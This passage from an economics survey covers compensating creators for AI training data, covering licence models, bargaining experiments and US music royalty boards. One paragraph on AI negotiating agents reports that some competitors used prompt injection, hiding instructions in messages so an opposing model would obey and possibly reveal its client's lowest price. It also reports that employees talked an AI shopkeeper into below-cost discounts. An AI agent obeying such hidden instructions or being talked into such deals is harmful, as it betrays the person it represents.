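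The licence beats the free exception because, in the model, reversing the fall in new work costs much less than the fall itself. Total gains rise with the square of A, and Peukert sets m at 0.5, so a given percentage fall in new work reduces the total by the same percentage. The assumed fall of 21.4% costs about $22 billion a year, and reversing it costs only $2.2 billion. No study has measured m for AI as a whole. Peukert chose 0.5 by reasoning that recent data matters a great deal in news but much less in fields where knowledge is stable. If m were below about 0.05, the free exception would beat the licence.

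The $2.2 billion is the weakest number in the calibration. Peukert bases the cost of a new work on an estimate for recorded music, which the study gives as $1.14 a song in 2011, or $1.64 in 2025 money. That is far too little to write and record a song. The model also has no count of actual works. It measures the stock as about 404, in the same units as users' willingness to pay, which makes the missing new work about 1.3 units. Multiplying 1.3 by $1.64 and reading the result in billions gives roughly the reported figure, but it is not an estimate of what writers and photographers would need. On the model's formulas, the licence still beats the exception until new work costs seven or eight times as much, though that margin is not very reassuring when the cost is this arbitrary.

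The calibration also assumes almost perfect competition between AI firms. The licence equals a royalty of about half of sales, much more than the "modest" rate that Peukert recommends. AI firms pass almost all of this on to users by doubling their prices, so users pay for the new work. Only about 1% of users leave, and profits hardly change. Peukert finds that with less competition or higher overhead, the best royalty falls and can reach zero.

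The overhead figure is an average for 19 of the 163 European collecting societies on Peukert's list, mostly large ones for music and photocopying. These societies know who their members are. A fund for AI training would have to find everyone who might have a claim, so its overhead would probably be higher than 10%.

### A rate that is too high or too low

Peukert shows that a royalty that is too high does much less harm than one that is too low. A slightly high rate makes AI a little more expensive and drives away a few users, whereas a low rate leaves the fund unable to pay for enough new work, which makes AI less valuable to everybody. By Peukert's formulas, the best rate is about 51%. Setting it at 60% would cost less than $0.3 billion a year, while setting it at 40% would cost about $8 billion. Peukert therefore advises regulators to err slightly on the high side, as the earlier argument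 about bargaining around a set rate also suggests.

The same asymmetry makes regulatory capture easier. A rate of 80% would reduce the total by only $1 billion to $2 billion, but it would bring creators nearly $6 billion more a year, mostly from users. A regulator following the advice to aim high would find it hard to distinguish self-interested lobbying for that rate from an honest argument for it.

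### The evidence that creators cut back

The case for any royalty in this model depends on creators producing less when nobody pays them for training. Peukert cites four studies, all of stock-photo platforms. Lin (2024) found that output fell by 21% on a platform that used its members' pictures for training and stayed stable on one that did not. Peukert and four co-authors studied Unsplash, a site where photographers give their pictures away, after it released images for commercial AI research. Photographers whose pictures were in the release cut their uploads by roughly 20% compared with other photographers on the site, and new contributions became less novel and less varied. The 21.4% in the model is that study's estimate for the period after August 2022, when generative AI services had become available.

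The other two studies measure something slightly different. Huang, Fu and Ghose (2023) found that contributions fell on a platform that introduced generative AI and rose on a competitor that banned it. Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that the number of images made without AI fell by about 20% after a platform started accepting AI-generated ones.

Three of the studies arrive at about 20%, but they do not all measure the same effect. Goldberg and Lam's photographers faced new competition from AI images, which a payment for training would not remove. In the Huang study, some contributors may have moved to the competitor, in which case total output fell by less than the platform's. All four studies count uploads, but a photographer can keep taking pictures without uploading them. Peukert acknowledges that none of the studies can show whether creators were reacting to an expected loss of income.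 That motive seems doubtful on Unsplash, where contributors were already unpaid.

Even if the fall in new work is real, a royalty would reverse it only if creators respond to money. There is some historical evidence that they do. After Napoleon's rule brought copyright to parts of Italy, composers there wrote more and better operas. But later laws that lengthened copyright terms in Britain and the United States mostly raised prices and led to little or no new work. An AI royalty would have to encourage new work as the Italian copyright did, and a small yearly payment to each of several million people might not.

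Developers can also lose access to new work even if people create as much as before. Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*, describe news organisations and image libraries moving material behind paywalls and signing exclusive deals with large AI companies. A statutory licence would reverse this only if it also required owners to give developers access to that material, because a right to copy a newspaper's articles is of little use to a developer who cannot reach them.

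### When payment costs creators their customers

In Peukert's model, users gain from the statutory licence because the royalty makes AI better. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, by Lijuan Luo, Emaad Manzoor, Nathan Yang and Fan Yao, examines a case where a royalty does not improve the AI. A platform such as Shutterstock sells photographers' pictures alongside pictures from an AI that it trained on their work. Customers' tastes are spread evenly along a line, with a better creator at one end and a weaker creator at the other. The further a customer is from a creator, the less that creator's work suits them, whereas the AI can match any taste. The platform sets one price for both creators' work and another for the AI's. If a creator leaves, the platform can no longer use her work to train the AI.

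Without payment for training, the platform keeps the price of human work low so that the weaker creator sells enough to stay. Once her share of the AI revenue covers her costs, the platform raises that price. The table gives the outcome for 1,000 customers, calculated from the paper's formulas and example values. The creators' qualities are 0.7 and 0.4, and they receive 30% of revenue.

| | No payment for training | Compulsory payment |
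|---|---|---|
| Customers of the better creator | 349 | 75 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of the AI | 602 | 925 |
| Price of creators' work | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of AI work | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Better creator's net income | 28 | 81 |
| Weaker creator's net income | 0 | 71 |
| Platform's profit | 429 | 389 |
| Customers' gain | 62 | 3 |
| Total | 519 | 544 |

Both creators earn more, and the total rises by about 5% because more customers get pictures that match their tastes exactly. But customers lose almost all their gain. The AI is equally good in both columns, since both creators supply data either way.

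The effect is fairly robust within the model. If the platform pays creators in proportion to how much their data improves the AI, money moves from the weaker creator to the better one, but the weaker creator still sells nothing. She regains customers only if the AI is hard enough to steer towards what people want. The effect would be smaller if the platform could keep a creator's data forever after she left, because it would have less reason to protect her sales.

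The result does not easily apply to a company like OpenAI, which does not set the price of novels and so cannot raise it to push readers towards a chatbot. Luo and colleagues also leave open whether creators who live on training payments would keep making new work, which is what Peukert's fund is meant to pay for.

### One buyer and many similar sellers

*Market Design for AI*, by Maryam Farboodi, Negin Golrezaei and Sepehr Shahshahani, reaches the opposite conclusion from Peukert about what a licensing market pays. In their model, each creator's work is a noisy signal of the best answer to a user's question, and a single AI developer buys the signals and combines them. Higher quality takes the creator more effort. Even if negotiating costs nothing, the quality of the combined data is exactly half of what would be best for society.

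A simple version shows where the half comes from. Suppose that work of quality k costs its creator k²/2 and that each unit of quality is worth 1 to the developer. The best outcome is for each creator to raise quality until the next unit costs 1, at k = 1. However, the developer must pay the same price for every unit, so offering more for the last one also raises the price of all the others. Its most profitable price is 0.5, and at that price creators stop at k = 0.5.

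Now suppose there are ten creators and the errors in their work have a correlation of 0.5. Ten overlapping works contain slightly less information than two independent ones, so a unit of quality from each creator is worth only 0.18. The best level of quality falls to 0.18, and the developer gets 0.09. Overlap makes the payments small, but in this version the single buyer cuts quality to half of the best level. The paper puts more weight on overlap than this and presents it as a joint cause of the shortfall.

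The paper also finds an "originality penalty." Creators who follow the crowd put in nearly as much effort as society would want, because society would not want much from them. The most original creators put in only about half as much as they should. The paper proposes an intermediary that would bargain for all creators and use part of the proceeds to pay a bonus for originality. However, someone would have to score originality, and creators with low scores would have a strong incentive to vote against the bonus.

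The paper is a preliminary draft, and its claim that AI quality eventually collapses is still a conjecture. Creators in the model can sell only to the developer, so they produce nothing when training is free, whereas real novelists also sell to readers. Real developers also compete with one another, and an owner can license the same archive to several of them. Still, the small size of the deals so far is more consistent with sellers having little bargaining power than with sellers taking 97% of revenue, although doubt about whether developers need permission also keeps prices down.

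### Pricing a harm that nobody has measured

The copyright models start from something researchers can observe, such as uploads or subscriptions, but a charge for the risk of accidents or misuse has to start from an estimate of something that may never have happened. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model six months early, and the early release carries a 1% chance of a $200 billion disaster. The expected harm is $2 billion, so a $2 billion charge would make the developer wait. But if experts' estimates of the chance range from 0.1% to 5%, the right charge could be anything from $0.2 billion to $10 billion. The developer should release the model early at the low end of that range but not at the high end.

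Liability does not require anyone to estimate the chance of harm in advance, because a court sets the damages after the harm occurs. However, a company cannot pay more than it has. If the developer in the example is worth $50 billion, a 1% chance of losing everything is an expected cost of $0.5 billion, so it releases the model.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model the regulation of algorithms whose external effects are uncertain. They find that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing produces the best outcome by itself. Approval can block the worst products, but it gives developers no reason to care about the harm that approved products still cause. Where testing is cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome, even when the developer's liability is limited. For the most advanced AI models, however,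 cheap tests may not reveal the dangers that matter most.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a technology that spreads across industries while society learns how dangerous it is. The best policy in their model is to adopt it gradually, because waiting gives people time to learn about the danger. If the damage would be large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Firms that do not bear all the damage adopt too quickly. A single rule for every industry helps but is generally not enough, because AI in a power grid can do more damage than AI in a film studio. An administrator would therefore need a different rate for each use and would have to revise the rates as evidence came in.

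Most proposed AI taxes use a much cruder base. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists data-centre electricity, carbon emissions, computing operations and the tokens that companies sell to users, which Korinek and Lockwood (2025) proposed taxing. The first two correspond fairly well to pollution. The others are easy to count but have little to do with danger, because a model may use as many tokens to plan a holiday as to plan a fraud. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a tax can also redistribute gains or pay for regulators. A token tax makes more sense for those purposes because it can raise money without matching the harm caused.

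Liability also has a measurement problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, especially when companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Responsibility may also be split between the developer, the company that built an application on the model, and the user. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours a simpler rule for a narrow class of catastrophic accidents, under which only the developer would be liable, without proof of fault and up to a legal limit. This reduces the cost of litigation and makes the risk easier to insure. But the developer would not pay for damage above the limit, so it would have no financial reason to prevent that damage.

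One response is to charge developers more for the smaller accidents that come first. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should award punitive damages when a developer causes harm it can pay for through conduct that also risked harm too large for it to pay for. The court would have to estimate the size of a disaster that did not happen, as a tax authority would, but it would have one real accident to base its estimate on.

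*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) favors private insurance over liability without fault as a more efficient way to cover unexpected AI losses, and cites car accidents and medical bills as areas where such insurance already works. Insurance that people buy for themselves would compensate victims quickly, without a dispute over who caused the harm. But potential victims would pay the premiums, and developers would have no more reason to be careful than before.

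## Experiments on bargaining over harms and rights

Coase's followers predict that people who could gain from a deal will reach one, while in holdout models each owner bluffs. Since the early 1980s, researchers have tested both predictions in the laboratory, usually by paying students according to the bargains they strike.

### Strangers in a room

Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer ran the best-known series of experiments, which McAdams (1998) describes in a review of experiments on law and economics. In the first, from 1982, two students received a chart of numbers, each with a payment for student A and another for student B. A coin flip made one of them the "controller," who could pick a number without the other's consent. If A was the controller and acted alone, A would pick number 6, which paid A $11 and B nothing. But number 1 paid A $4 and B $10, the highest total on the chart.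 If B gave A $8 of that $10, both would be better off, with $12 for A and $2 for B.

Of 24 pairs who bargained over this chart, 23 chose number 1. Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee confirmed that the bargaining caused this result. In their experiment with a similar chart, none of 12 decisions reached the highest total when they banned payments between the students, compared with 15 of 17 when they allowed payments.

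Hoffman and Spitzer (1986), in *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups*, repeated the exercise with groups of three, four, ten and twenty. McAdams reports that 93% of the 445 decisions gave the highest total payoff, and 98% of those in groups of ten and twenty did. These results seem to conflict seriously with the holdout models, in which twenty owners would almost never all accept a single offer, but the students sat together, could tell each other what they stood to gain, and bargained over a few dollars. McAdams notes that disagreement is common when experimental subjects bargain anonymously, which is much closer to the situation of an AI developer and the novelists whose work is in its training set.

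In Hoffman and Spitzer's first study, over half of the 114 bargains ended within a dollar of an even split, so many controllers accepted less than they could have taken alone. Even splits became less common when the controller had won the position in a game and the experimenters described it as earned. In Harrison and McKee's experiment, they fell from nine bargains in fifteen to one in nine when the gain from a deal rose from $1 to $2. Even splits among students bargaining over small sums are therefore not a good reason to expect a developer and a publisher to split millions of dollars evenly.

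A training licence also has more than one term to settle. Stewart Schwab had students negotiate a labour contract with four terms, and only 20% of the 108 contracts captured all the possible gains. Schwab also varied the default rule that applied if the contract did not mention moving work to another plant. The students could change the default, and which one they started with made no significant difference to how often they reached the best result on that term. But union negotiators got better contracts overall when the default favoured them, and management did worse. If training counts as fair use, the default would similarly favour developers, and authors would have to give something up to change it.

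### Why owners ask more than buyers offer

The students in Hoffman and Spitzer's studies bargained over money, which is worth the same to everyone. *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) compared trade in money with trade in ordinary goods. The researchers gave half of a class tokens that each student could cash in for a stated sum and let the other half bid for them, then did the same with coffee mugs, pens and folding binoculars. Since the goods were handed out at random, about half of them should have changed hands.

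In four experiments with about 180 students, trade in tokens reached 91% of the predicted volume, but trade in goods reached only 31%. Owners typically asked for more than twice what buyers would pay. The trading rules were identical, so the cost of trading cannot explain the difference. Economists call this pattern the endowment effect, meaning that people value a thing more once they own it.

A further experiment ruled out the explanation that owners asked for more because the mug had made them richer. Of 77 students, some owned a mug and named a selling price, while others, called choosers, had no mug and chose between a mug and cash at each price. Both groups faced the same choice, but the median value was $7.12 for owners and $3.12 for choosers.

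Kahneman and colleagues also had 35 pairs of students bargain directly. In the first round, one student held a ticket worth $3 to its owner and $5 to the other student, and 29 pairs traded. In the second, the student without the ticket offered to sell a chocolate bar, and only seven pairs traded. With ownership assigned at random, about seventeen sales would be expected.

The researchers expect no endowment effect for goods that people hold only to resell. A media company's archive is closer to such a good, like the tokens in the experiments, than a novelist's book, which is more like the mugs. The experiments are therefore one more reason to expect companies to sign licences more readily than individuals do.

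An author who licenses a book still keeps it, however, and so might ask for less than a seller who gives up the work. Christopher Buccafusco and Christopher Sprigman tested this with a contest in which ten haiku competed for a $50 prize. The writers could sell their chance of winning the prize but kept their poems. The average chance was worth $5, but in one version of the experiment the writers asked for about $20 and bidders offered about $9.

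In *The Creativity Effect*, Buccafusco and Sprigman (2011) recruited twenty painting students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. Each entered a painting in one of two contests with a $100 prize, so a painting's chance of winning was worth $10 on average. Forty law students acted as either buyers or owners, and each owner received the chance of winning for a painting by someone else. On average, the painters asked $74.53 for their chance, the owners asked $40.67 and the buyers offered $17.88. Buccafusco and Sprigman attribute the painters' prices to their being too optimistic about the quality of their own work.

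The samples are small, and the comparison between painters and owners is weaker than the one between owners and buyers. Law students were randomly assigned to be owners, but the painters were a separate group with different training, so their higher prices may not come only from having made the work. The contest also paid only the best of ten, whereas a training licence would pay for one work among millions, so pride would probably raise the price less. An author could still overestimate how much a model depends on her book.

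Buccafusco and Sprigman conclude that intellectual property law might do better with more liability rules. An earlier experiment by Jeffrey Rachlinski and Forest Jourden supports this conclusion, because owners asked for more than buyers offered only when the law let the owners refuse to sell. But the result also fits García's point about perceived control. If owners value the power to refuse, their high price partly reflects what that power is worth to them.

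### One buyer and several sellers

Experiments on holdout usually have students play landowners whose plots a buyer is trying to assemble. *Who's holding out?* (Winn and McCarter 2018) tested free bargaining against eminent domain, the power to force a sale at a set price. Under free bargaining, delays and failed projects cost the participants 18.8% of the available gains. Much of the loss came from buyers who offered too little, and less from sellers who held out for more.

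When buyers could force a sale, the loss was 19.4%. The projects went ahead, but participants spent money to influence the official price, and some owners had to sell land that was worth more to them than to the buyer. This is direct evidence on capture, and it suggests that a set price may replace the cost of haggling with a cost of lobbying. The experimenters chose how easily participants could influence the price, so how far the result applies to a royalty board depends on how easily the parties can influence the board's price.

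Results vary widely between designs. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours market solutions, reports that assembly failed 9.8% of the time on average across studies, with rates ranging from zero to 59.4%. It also reports two experiments in which forced sales made assembly more frequent but had drawbacks. In a separate policy brief, Mercatus Center researchers conclude from their experiments that forced sales are unnecessary. Buyers in those experiments had five rounds to make a deal and lost 5% of their earnings for each round in which a seller refused, which gave them good reason to offer a fair price early.

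Another experiment, *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem*, tested the common belief that the last seller to bargain gets the most. Where the contracts bound the buyer even if the project failed, any advantage went to the first seller. Contrary to the Mercatus brief, the paper concludes that fully overcoming holdout may require subsidies or compulsory purchase. The experiment used only two sellers, who knew what the land was worth to everyone and lost nothing by delaying.

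These experiments involved far fewer owners than a training set does, and their buyers needed every plot, whereas a developer can choose among texts. In other land experiments, competition between sellers reduced both holdout and the price.

### Bargaining around a lawsuit

In most of these experiments everyone knew who held which right, but authors and AI developers don't know this, because American courts have yet to settle whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues studied bargaining under legal uncertainty. They gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony from a real accident case, told them that a judge had already set an award, and had them negotiate as plaintiff and defendant. On average, the plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than the defendants did, although the actual award was only $30,560.

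In a second study, described by McAdams, 94% of pairs settled when they read the case before learning their roles, compared with 72% when they learned their roles first. Publishers and AI developers have read every fair use ruling already knowing which side they were on. More rulings may therefore bring their expectations together less than one would hope, unless a ruling decides the question outright.

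Laboratory subjects are also required to bargain, which people outside the laboratory may never do. McAdams points out that someone who lives beside a noisy dog kennel may not think of offering the owner money for quiet, and that a hard bargainer may pretend to have no interest in meeting. Coase built much of his argument on nuisance cases, which are disputes over things like a neighbour's noise or smells. In *Do Parties to Nuisance Cases Bargain After Judgment?*, Farnsworth (1999) took twenty such cases that had gone to judgment and asked the lawyers on both sides whether the parties had bargained afterwards.

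The parties had not bargained in any of the twenty cases. Farnsworth also asked whether they would have bargained if the other side had won, and the lawyers generally thought not. They blamed animosity between the parties and a distaste for selling such rights for cash. A chart of payoffs leaves out both obstacles. A later laboratory experiment, *Emotional bargaining after litigation* (2024), created animosity before the negotiation and found that this led to fewer deals.

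The study's twenty cases probably overrepresent neighbours who could not make a deal, since those who could would tend to settle before judgment. In some cases the winner may also have valued the right more than the loser did, leaving nothing to bargain over. Even so, a court ruling that authors have a right to refuse would not by itself lead to licences, particularly from authors who regard training as theft. Such feelings seem to deter companies less. Jurcys and Fenwick note that the music startups Suno and Udio reached settlements and licensing deals with major rightsholders such as Warner after being criticised for training on music without permission.

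### Software agents as negotiators

Jurcys and Fenwick propose using negotiating agents to bring individual creators into this market. Under this arrangement, which they call agentic copyright, a creator's agent would negotiate access, credit and payment with a user's agent. A photographer could then sell a licence worth a few cents, which no human would bother to negotiate. To limit collusion and other problems they expect, they would add legal rules, technical protocols and oversight of the agent market as a whole. They make a legal argument for the system but do not test it.

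The claim about cost is plausible for the negotiation itself. If each negotiation used one cent of computing, a developer could negotiate with 100 million owners for $1 million. But the agents would still have to prove that their clients own the works, and someone would have to check what the developer did with the works and pay for the supervision.

In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT reported on a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents, which asked questions and expressed gratitude, reached more deals and did better overall. Dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share. Long conversations more often ended without a deal. Some entrants also used prompt injection, hiding instructions in a message so that the other side's model would obey them. An agent tricked into revealing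 its client's lowest acceptable price would solve the problem of hidden information, but at the client's expense.

Also in 2025, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had agents buy and sell consumer products. Some models got much better prices for their users than others, and some agents overspent their budgets or accepted unreasonable deals. Models have made similar mistakes with people. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop in 2025, employees talked it into discounts, and it sold some items below cost. Newer models and stricter procedures largely ended the losses later that year, so such errors probably don't predict well how agents will behave in a licensing market.

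Differences between agents may last longer, because they depend on how much better one side's model is than the other's. In a marketplace that Anthropic described in 2026, Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees and made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. Employees whose agents ran on a stronger model got better terms, and those with the weaker model did not seem to notice. In a licensing market, the developer would presumably use its best model, and the novelist's agent might run on a model sold by the same developer.

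These were deals over a few dollars between two parties, for goods that clearly belonged to the seller. Microsoft researchers simulated a larger market, called Magentic Marketplace, in which agents for customers dealt with agents for businesses. The agents came close to the best outcome when the search tool showed them the right options, but did much worse as the market grew. They also tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business ten to thirty times as much advantage as making a better offer.

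A buyer that behaved like this in a market for training text would favour whoever first offered an adequate archive, more likely a large publisher than a novelist. A better agent would compare more offers before choosing, which would help the developer find the cheapest seller and could further lower the price for any one author.

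## The record of royalty boards

The American music industry offers a much longer test of set prices than laboratory bargains, which last an hour or two and involve small sums. Since 1909, once a song has come out on a record, anyone else has been free to record it without the owner's permission by paying a price that Congress or a tribunal sets.

Recorded music involves two copyrights. A songwriter or music publisher owns the song, and a record label usually owns the recording. A company that copies a song onto a record pays the song's owner a mechanical royalty, a term that dates from piano rolls. *Past and Present Copyright Tribunals for Setting Royalties in the United States* (Ruwe, 2025) traces the royalty to a 1908 Supreme Court ruling that piano rolls were not copies because nobody could read them. Congress overrode the ruling a year later. It gave owners a right to payment but no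 general right to refuse permission, and set the price by statute at two cents a copy.

Most scholars justify such licences by the cost of dealing with many separate owners. Victor argues that they were also meant to hold down owners' pay so that new ways of distributing music could spread. They did hold it down, as the price stayed at two cents until the Copyright Act of 1976 raised it to 2.75 cents from 1978. Consumer prices had risen about sevenfold by then, so a rate that kept pace would have been about 14 cents.

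### Three tribunals

The 1976 Act also created licences for cable television, jukeboxes and public broadcasting. Congress set up the Copyright Royalty Tribunal to adjust the rates and divide the cable and jukebox money, and the President appointed its five commissioners. In *The Operation of the Copyright Royalty Tribunal*, Campbell (1981) told Congress on behalf of its auditors that only one commissioner had a significant background in copyright and none had experience of setting rates. The commissioners had no staff lawyer and no power to demand documents, and one complained of receiving "only the evidence which the parties chose to present."

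William Patry, a lawyer for the House subcommittee that later abolished the Tribunal, was harsher. He reports in *Why there is no Copyright Royalty Tribunal* (2005) that a senator called the Tribunal a "dumping ground" for people to whom the President owed a small favour. Hearings took up about two weeks a year. By 1993 the members were feuding so badly that the chair refused to send out a rule after losing the vote on it, and companies reported that members were lobbying them in private. Patry is hardly neutral, but the commissioners themselves had told the auditors that the job would take little more than half their time.

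Nobody in these accounts accuses a publisher or record label of choosing the commissioners, so the appointments were patronage more than capture. But novices without a staff had to rely on the lawyers and economists the industry sent, which gave organised interests some of the advantage they would have had from capture.

In 1993 Congress replaced the commissioners with panels of three arbitrators, each panel appointed for a single case. In disputes over rates, the parties paid the arbitrators. Patry and the subcommittee hoped the expense would push the parties to settle, but it did not, partly because a small party that held out could force a full proceeding. Marybeth Peters, the head of the Copyright Office, told Congress in *CARP (Copyright Arbitration Royalty Panel) Structure and Process* (2002) that arbitrators charged $200 to $400 an hour. At $300 an hour, three arbitrators working full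 time for the 180 days the law allowed would have cost more than $900,000. In the webcasting case, which set rates for internet radio, the arbitrators' fees exceeded the Tribunal's budget for its last year.

Peters also found it hard to recruit arbitrators who knew copyright law, because most who did had a conflict of interest. Only three of the panels' nine reports were acceptable. Even so, Peters considered the panels' decisions better than the Tribunal's.

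Congress created the present Copyright Royalty Board in 2004. It has three full-time judges who earn government salaries and serve staggered six-year terms. The law requires one of them to know copyright and another to know economics.

### How a rate case works

The Board opens a case about two years before the existing rates expire. Anyone with a significant interest can ask to take part, for a $150 fee. The participants then have three months to negotiate. Those who do not settle must file their evidence and witness statements before seeing the other side's documents. Discovery, rebuttals and a hearing follow, and the judges must decide at least 15 days before the old rates expire. The Register of Copyrights checks the decision for legal errors, and a dissatisfied party can appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

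The judges must set royalties for internet radio, and since 2018 for songs, at the rate a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed on. Until 2018 the law on songs gave the judges four policy aims instead: making works widely available, giving owners a fair return, reflecting what each side contributed, and avoiding disruption to the industries. Victor thinks the change was a mistake because copying the market abandons the licence's purpose of helping new technology, but also thinks the new test is loose enough for judges to keep pursuing that purpose.

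The willing-buyer test is difficult to apply because the licence prevents owners from withholding the right, so nobody can observe its free-market price. Each side therefore hires economists to propose a benchmark, a price from a comparable setting that they adjust for the differences. An earlier settlement is one candidate, but the parties to it will have bargained with the judges' likely decision in mind. Contracts between record labels and on-demand streaming services are another, since no compulsory licence covers on-demand streaming of recordings. But a service needs the catalogues of all three major labels, so each label can charge as though it were essential, which is Cournot's problem with complements. The judges have reduced such benchmarks in webcasting cases for this reason.

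The judges can't avoid the problem by using simpler criteria. Campbell noted that the Tribunal once held two days of hearings on what inflation is and how to measure it.

Separate tribunals can also set very different prices for the same piece of music. According to *Toward an Efficient Licensing and Rate-Setting Regime* (2016), the internet radio service Pandora streamed Pharrell Williams's "Happy" more than 43 million times in the first three months of 2014. It paid $56,000 for the recording and $2,700 for the song. A different court oversaw the song rates, and the law barred it from considering what recordings earned. Publishers had lobbied for the ban in the 1990s because they feared the new royalty for recordings would reduce their own. By 2014 they wanted it lifted, and Congress repealed it in 2018.

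### Phonorecords III

Phonorecords III, a case that opened in 2016, set the royalties that streaming services owed for songs from 2018 to 2022. Under an earlier settlement, the services' headline rate had been 10.5% of revenue. In January 2018 two of the three judges decided, over the third's dissent, to raise it in steps to 15.1%. They also removed the cap on an alternative formula, which gave songwriters a percentage of whatever the services paid the record labels. Without the cap, a label that negotiated a higher price would automatically have raised the songwriters' royalty too.

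Amazon, Google, Pandora and Spotify appealed, and in 2020 the D.C. Circuit sent much of the decision back. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing Phonorecords* (2023) lists three faults the court found. The Board's judges had not given the parties adequate notice of the new structure, and they had not explained why they rejected the earlier settlement as a benchmark. They had also changed a definition after their initial decision without identifying legal authority to do so.

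That definition covered bundles, in which a service sells music together with something else. Suppose a service charges $12 for music and another product, which would cost $10 and $7 if sold separately. The judges' first version subtracted the other product's price from the bundle's, which left $5 of music revenue. Their revised version counted the music's separate price of $10. At a rate of 15.1%, songwriters and publishers would get about 76 cents under the first version and $1.51 under the second, so the definition mattered more than the increase in the headline rate.

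The judges took new evidence and briefs, heard argument in March 2022 and ruled that July. They kept the 15.1% rate and the steps towards it, from 11.4% in 2018 through 12.3%, 13.3% and 14.2%. The services won on almost everything else, including the older structure, its caps and the first definition of bundle revenue. The parties then argued about the wording of the regulations, and the rates became final on 10 August 2023, more than seven months after the period they covered had ended. The services had to recalculate what they owed for five past years.

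Throughout this period, neither side knew the price of an input the services needed. When Spotify listed its shares in 2018, it warned investors that a change in these rates could make some of its services uneconomic.

Cases can also run late when nobody disagrees. In September 2024 the parties to a smaller case, on subscription music services, filed a settlement. According to their *Letter to the Copyright Royalty Board* (2025), the only comment during the first consultation came from the parties themselves, who had spotted a typographical error. They sent the letter in December 2025, ten days after the judges' legal deadline, and the judges adopted the settlement in March 2026. A change of judge can also cause delay. According to the Copyright Royalty Board's *Announcements* (2026), the parties to the main webcasting case had to repeat their closing arguments in February 2026 because the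 Board had a new interim chief judge. The period covered by the rates had already begun on 1 January.

### The cost of taking part

The public side of the system has been cheap. The Tribunal spent about $460,000 in 1980, and administration took 3.3% of the cable and jukebox royalties for 1978, compared with the 10% used in Peukert's model for AI. The parties bear most of the cost, and their legal bills are rarely disclosed.

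Those bills can be large enough to deter publishers from contesting a rate. From 2006 record companies paid 9.1 cents for each song on a CD, vinyl record or download. David Israelite, the head of the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA), called that rate unfair but did not contest it. According to Music Business Worldwide (2022), he reasoned that winning a 10% increase would cost more than the increase was worth.

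The trade magazine Billboard estimated that a rate of 12 cents would have brought publishers and songwriters an extra $42.4 million in 2021. On that basis, a 10% increase would be worth about $13 million a year, or $66 million over the five years that a rate lasts. Billboard's estimate was deliberately generous, but a single case would still have to be extraordinarily expensive for Israelite's claim to hold across the whole industry. Another reason for the publishers to keep quiet was that they wanted support from the record companies, which pay this royalty, in the larger fight with the streaming services.

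### Settlements that bind everyone

The NMPA and a Nashville songwriters' association settled with the three major record companies to keep the rate at 9.1 cents through 2027. They asked the Board to apply the deal to the whole industry. Universal, Sony and Warner each own a major publisher as well as a major label, so the same corporate groups were on both sides of the negotiation. When one group owns both the recording and the publishing rights, each extra cent of royalty goes from its label to its publisher, which then owes the songwriter perhaps half of it or more, so the group as a whole loses money.

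The judges could examine the deal closely because one participant objected: George Johnson, a Nashville songwriter whose name is also on the 2020 appeal in Phonorecords III. In March 2022 the judges rejected the settlement and called 16 years at a fixed rate unreasonable. They had no evidence of misconduct, but said the common ownership provided "smoke." They also could not put a value on a side agreement that spared the labels late-payment fees.

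The record companies responded with an emergency motion, arguing that any higher rate should apply to Johnson alone, since no other songwriter or publisher outside the settlement had paid to take part. The parties later agreed on 12 cents with annual adjustments for inflation. RAIN News' *CRB raises mechanical royalty for music creators* gives the 2026 rate as 13.1 cents, and Newsroom America's *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026) reports that it will rise to 13.6 cents in 2027. Johnson had asked for 56 cents, but Johnson's persistence still gave the judges the opening for an increase of almost a third, which the industry's main trade body had not thought worth pursuing.

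When no participant objects to a settlement, the judges do much less. In a March 2026 webcasting rule, the Copyright Royalty Board described adopting such a settlement as "principally a ministerial function." The largest parties can then set the price for everyone without influencing a judge.

The settling parties have a reasonable defence. Most of the market takes part in the negotiations, Congress wanted to encourage settlements, and litigation is expensive and uncertain. The signatories to a new settlement they proposed in 2026 also include the main association of independent labels and a coalition of music artists.

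In 1981 several interest groups defended the adversarial system to Campbell's team, arguing that the Tribunal didn't need power to demand documents because cross-examination would expose the weaknesses in any group's claims. Campbell replied that a lawyer can cross-examine only on evidence that the other side has already submitted. Discovery has since reduced that problem, and the publishers and streaming services in Phonorecords III were real opponents. But the adversarial system does little to test a rate when the same corporate groups are on both sides. A royalty board for AI could face a similar conflict if media companies held large stakes in the developers that paid them.

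Parties can also bypass the Board and appeal to Congress. On 26 June 2007, dozens of internet radio stations went silent for a day to protest a large increase in their royalty rates. Congress later passed laws that let them negotiate lower rates.

### Who receives the money

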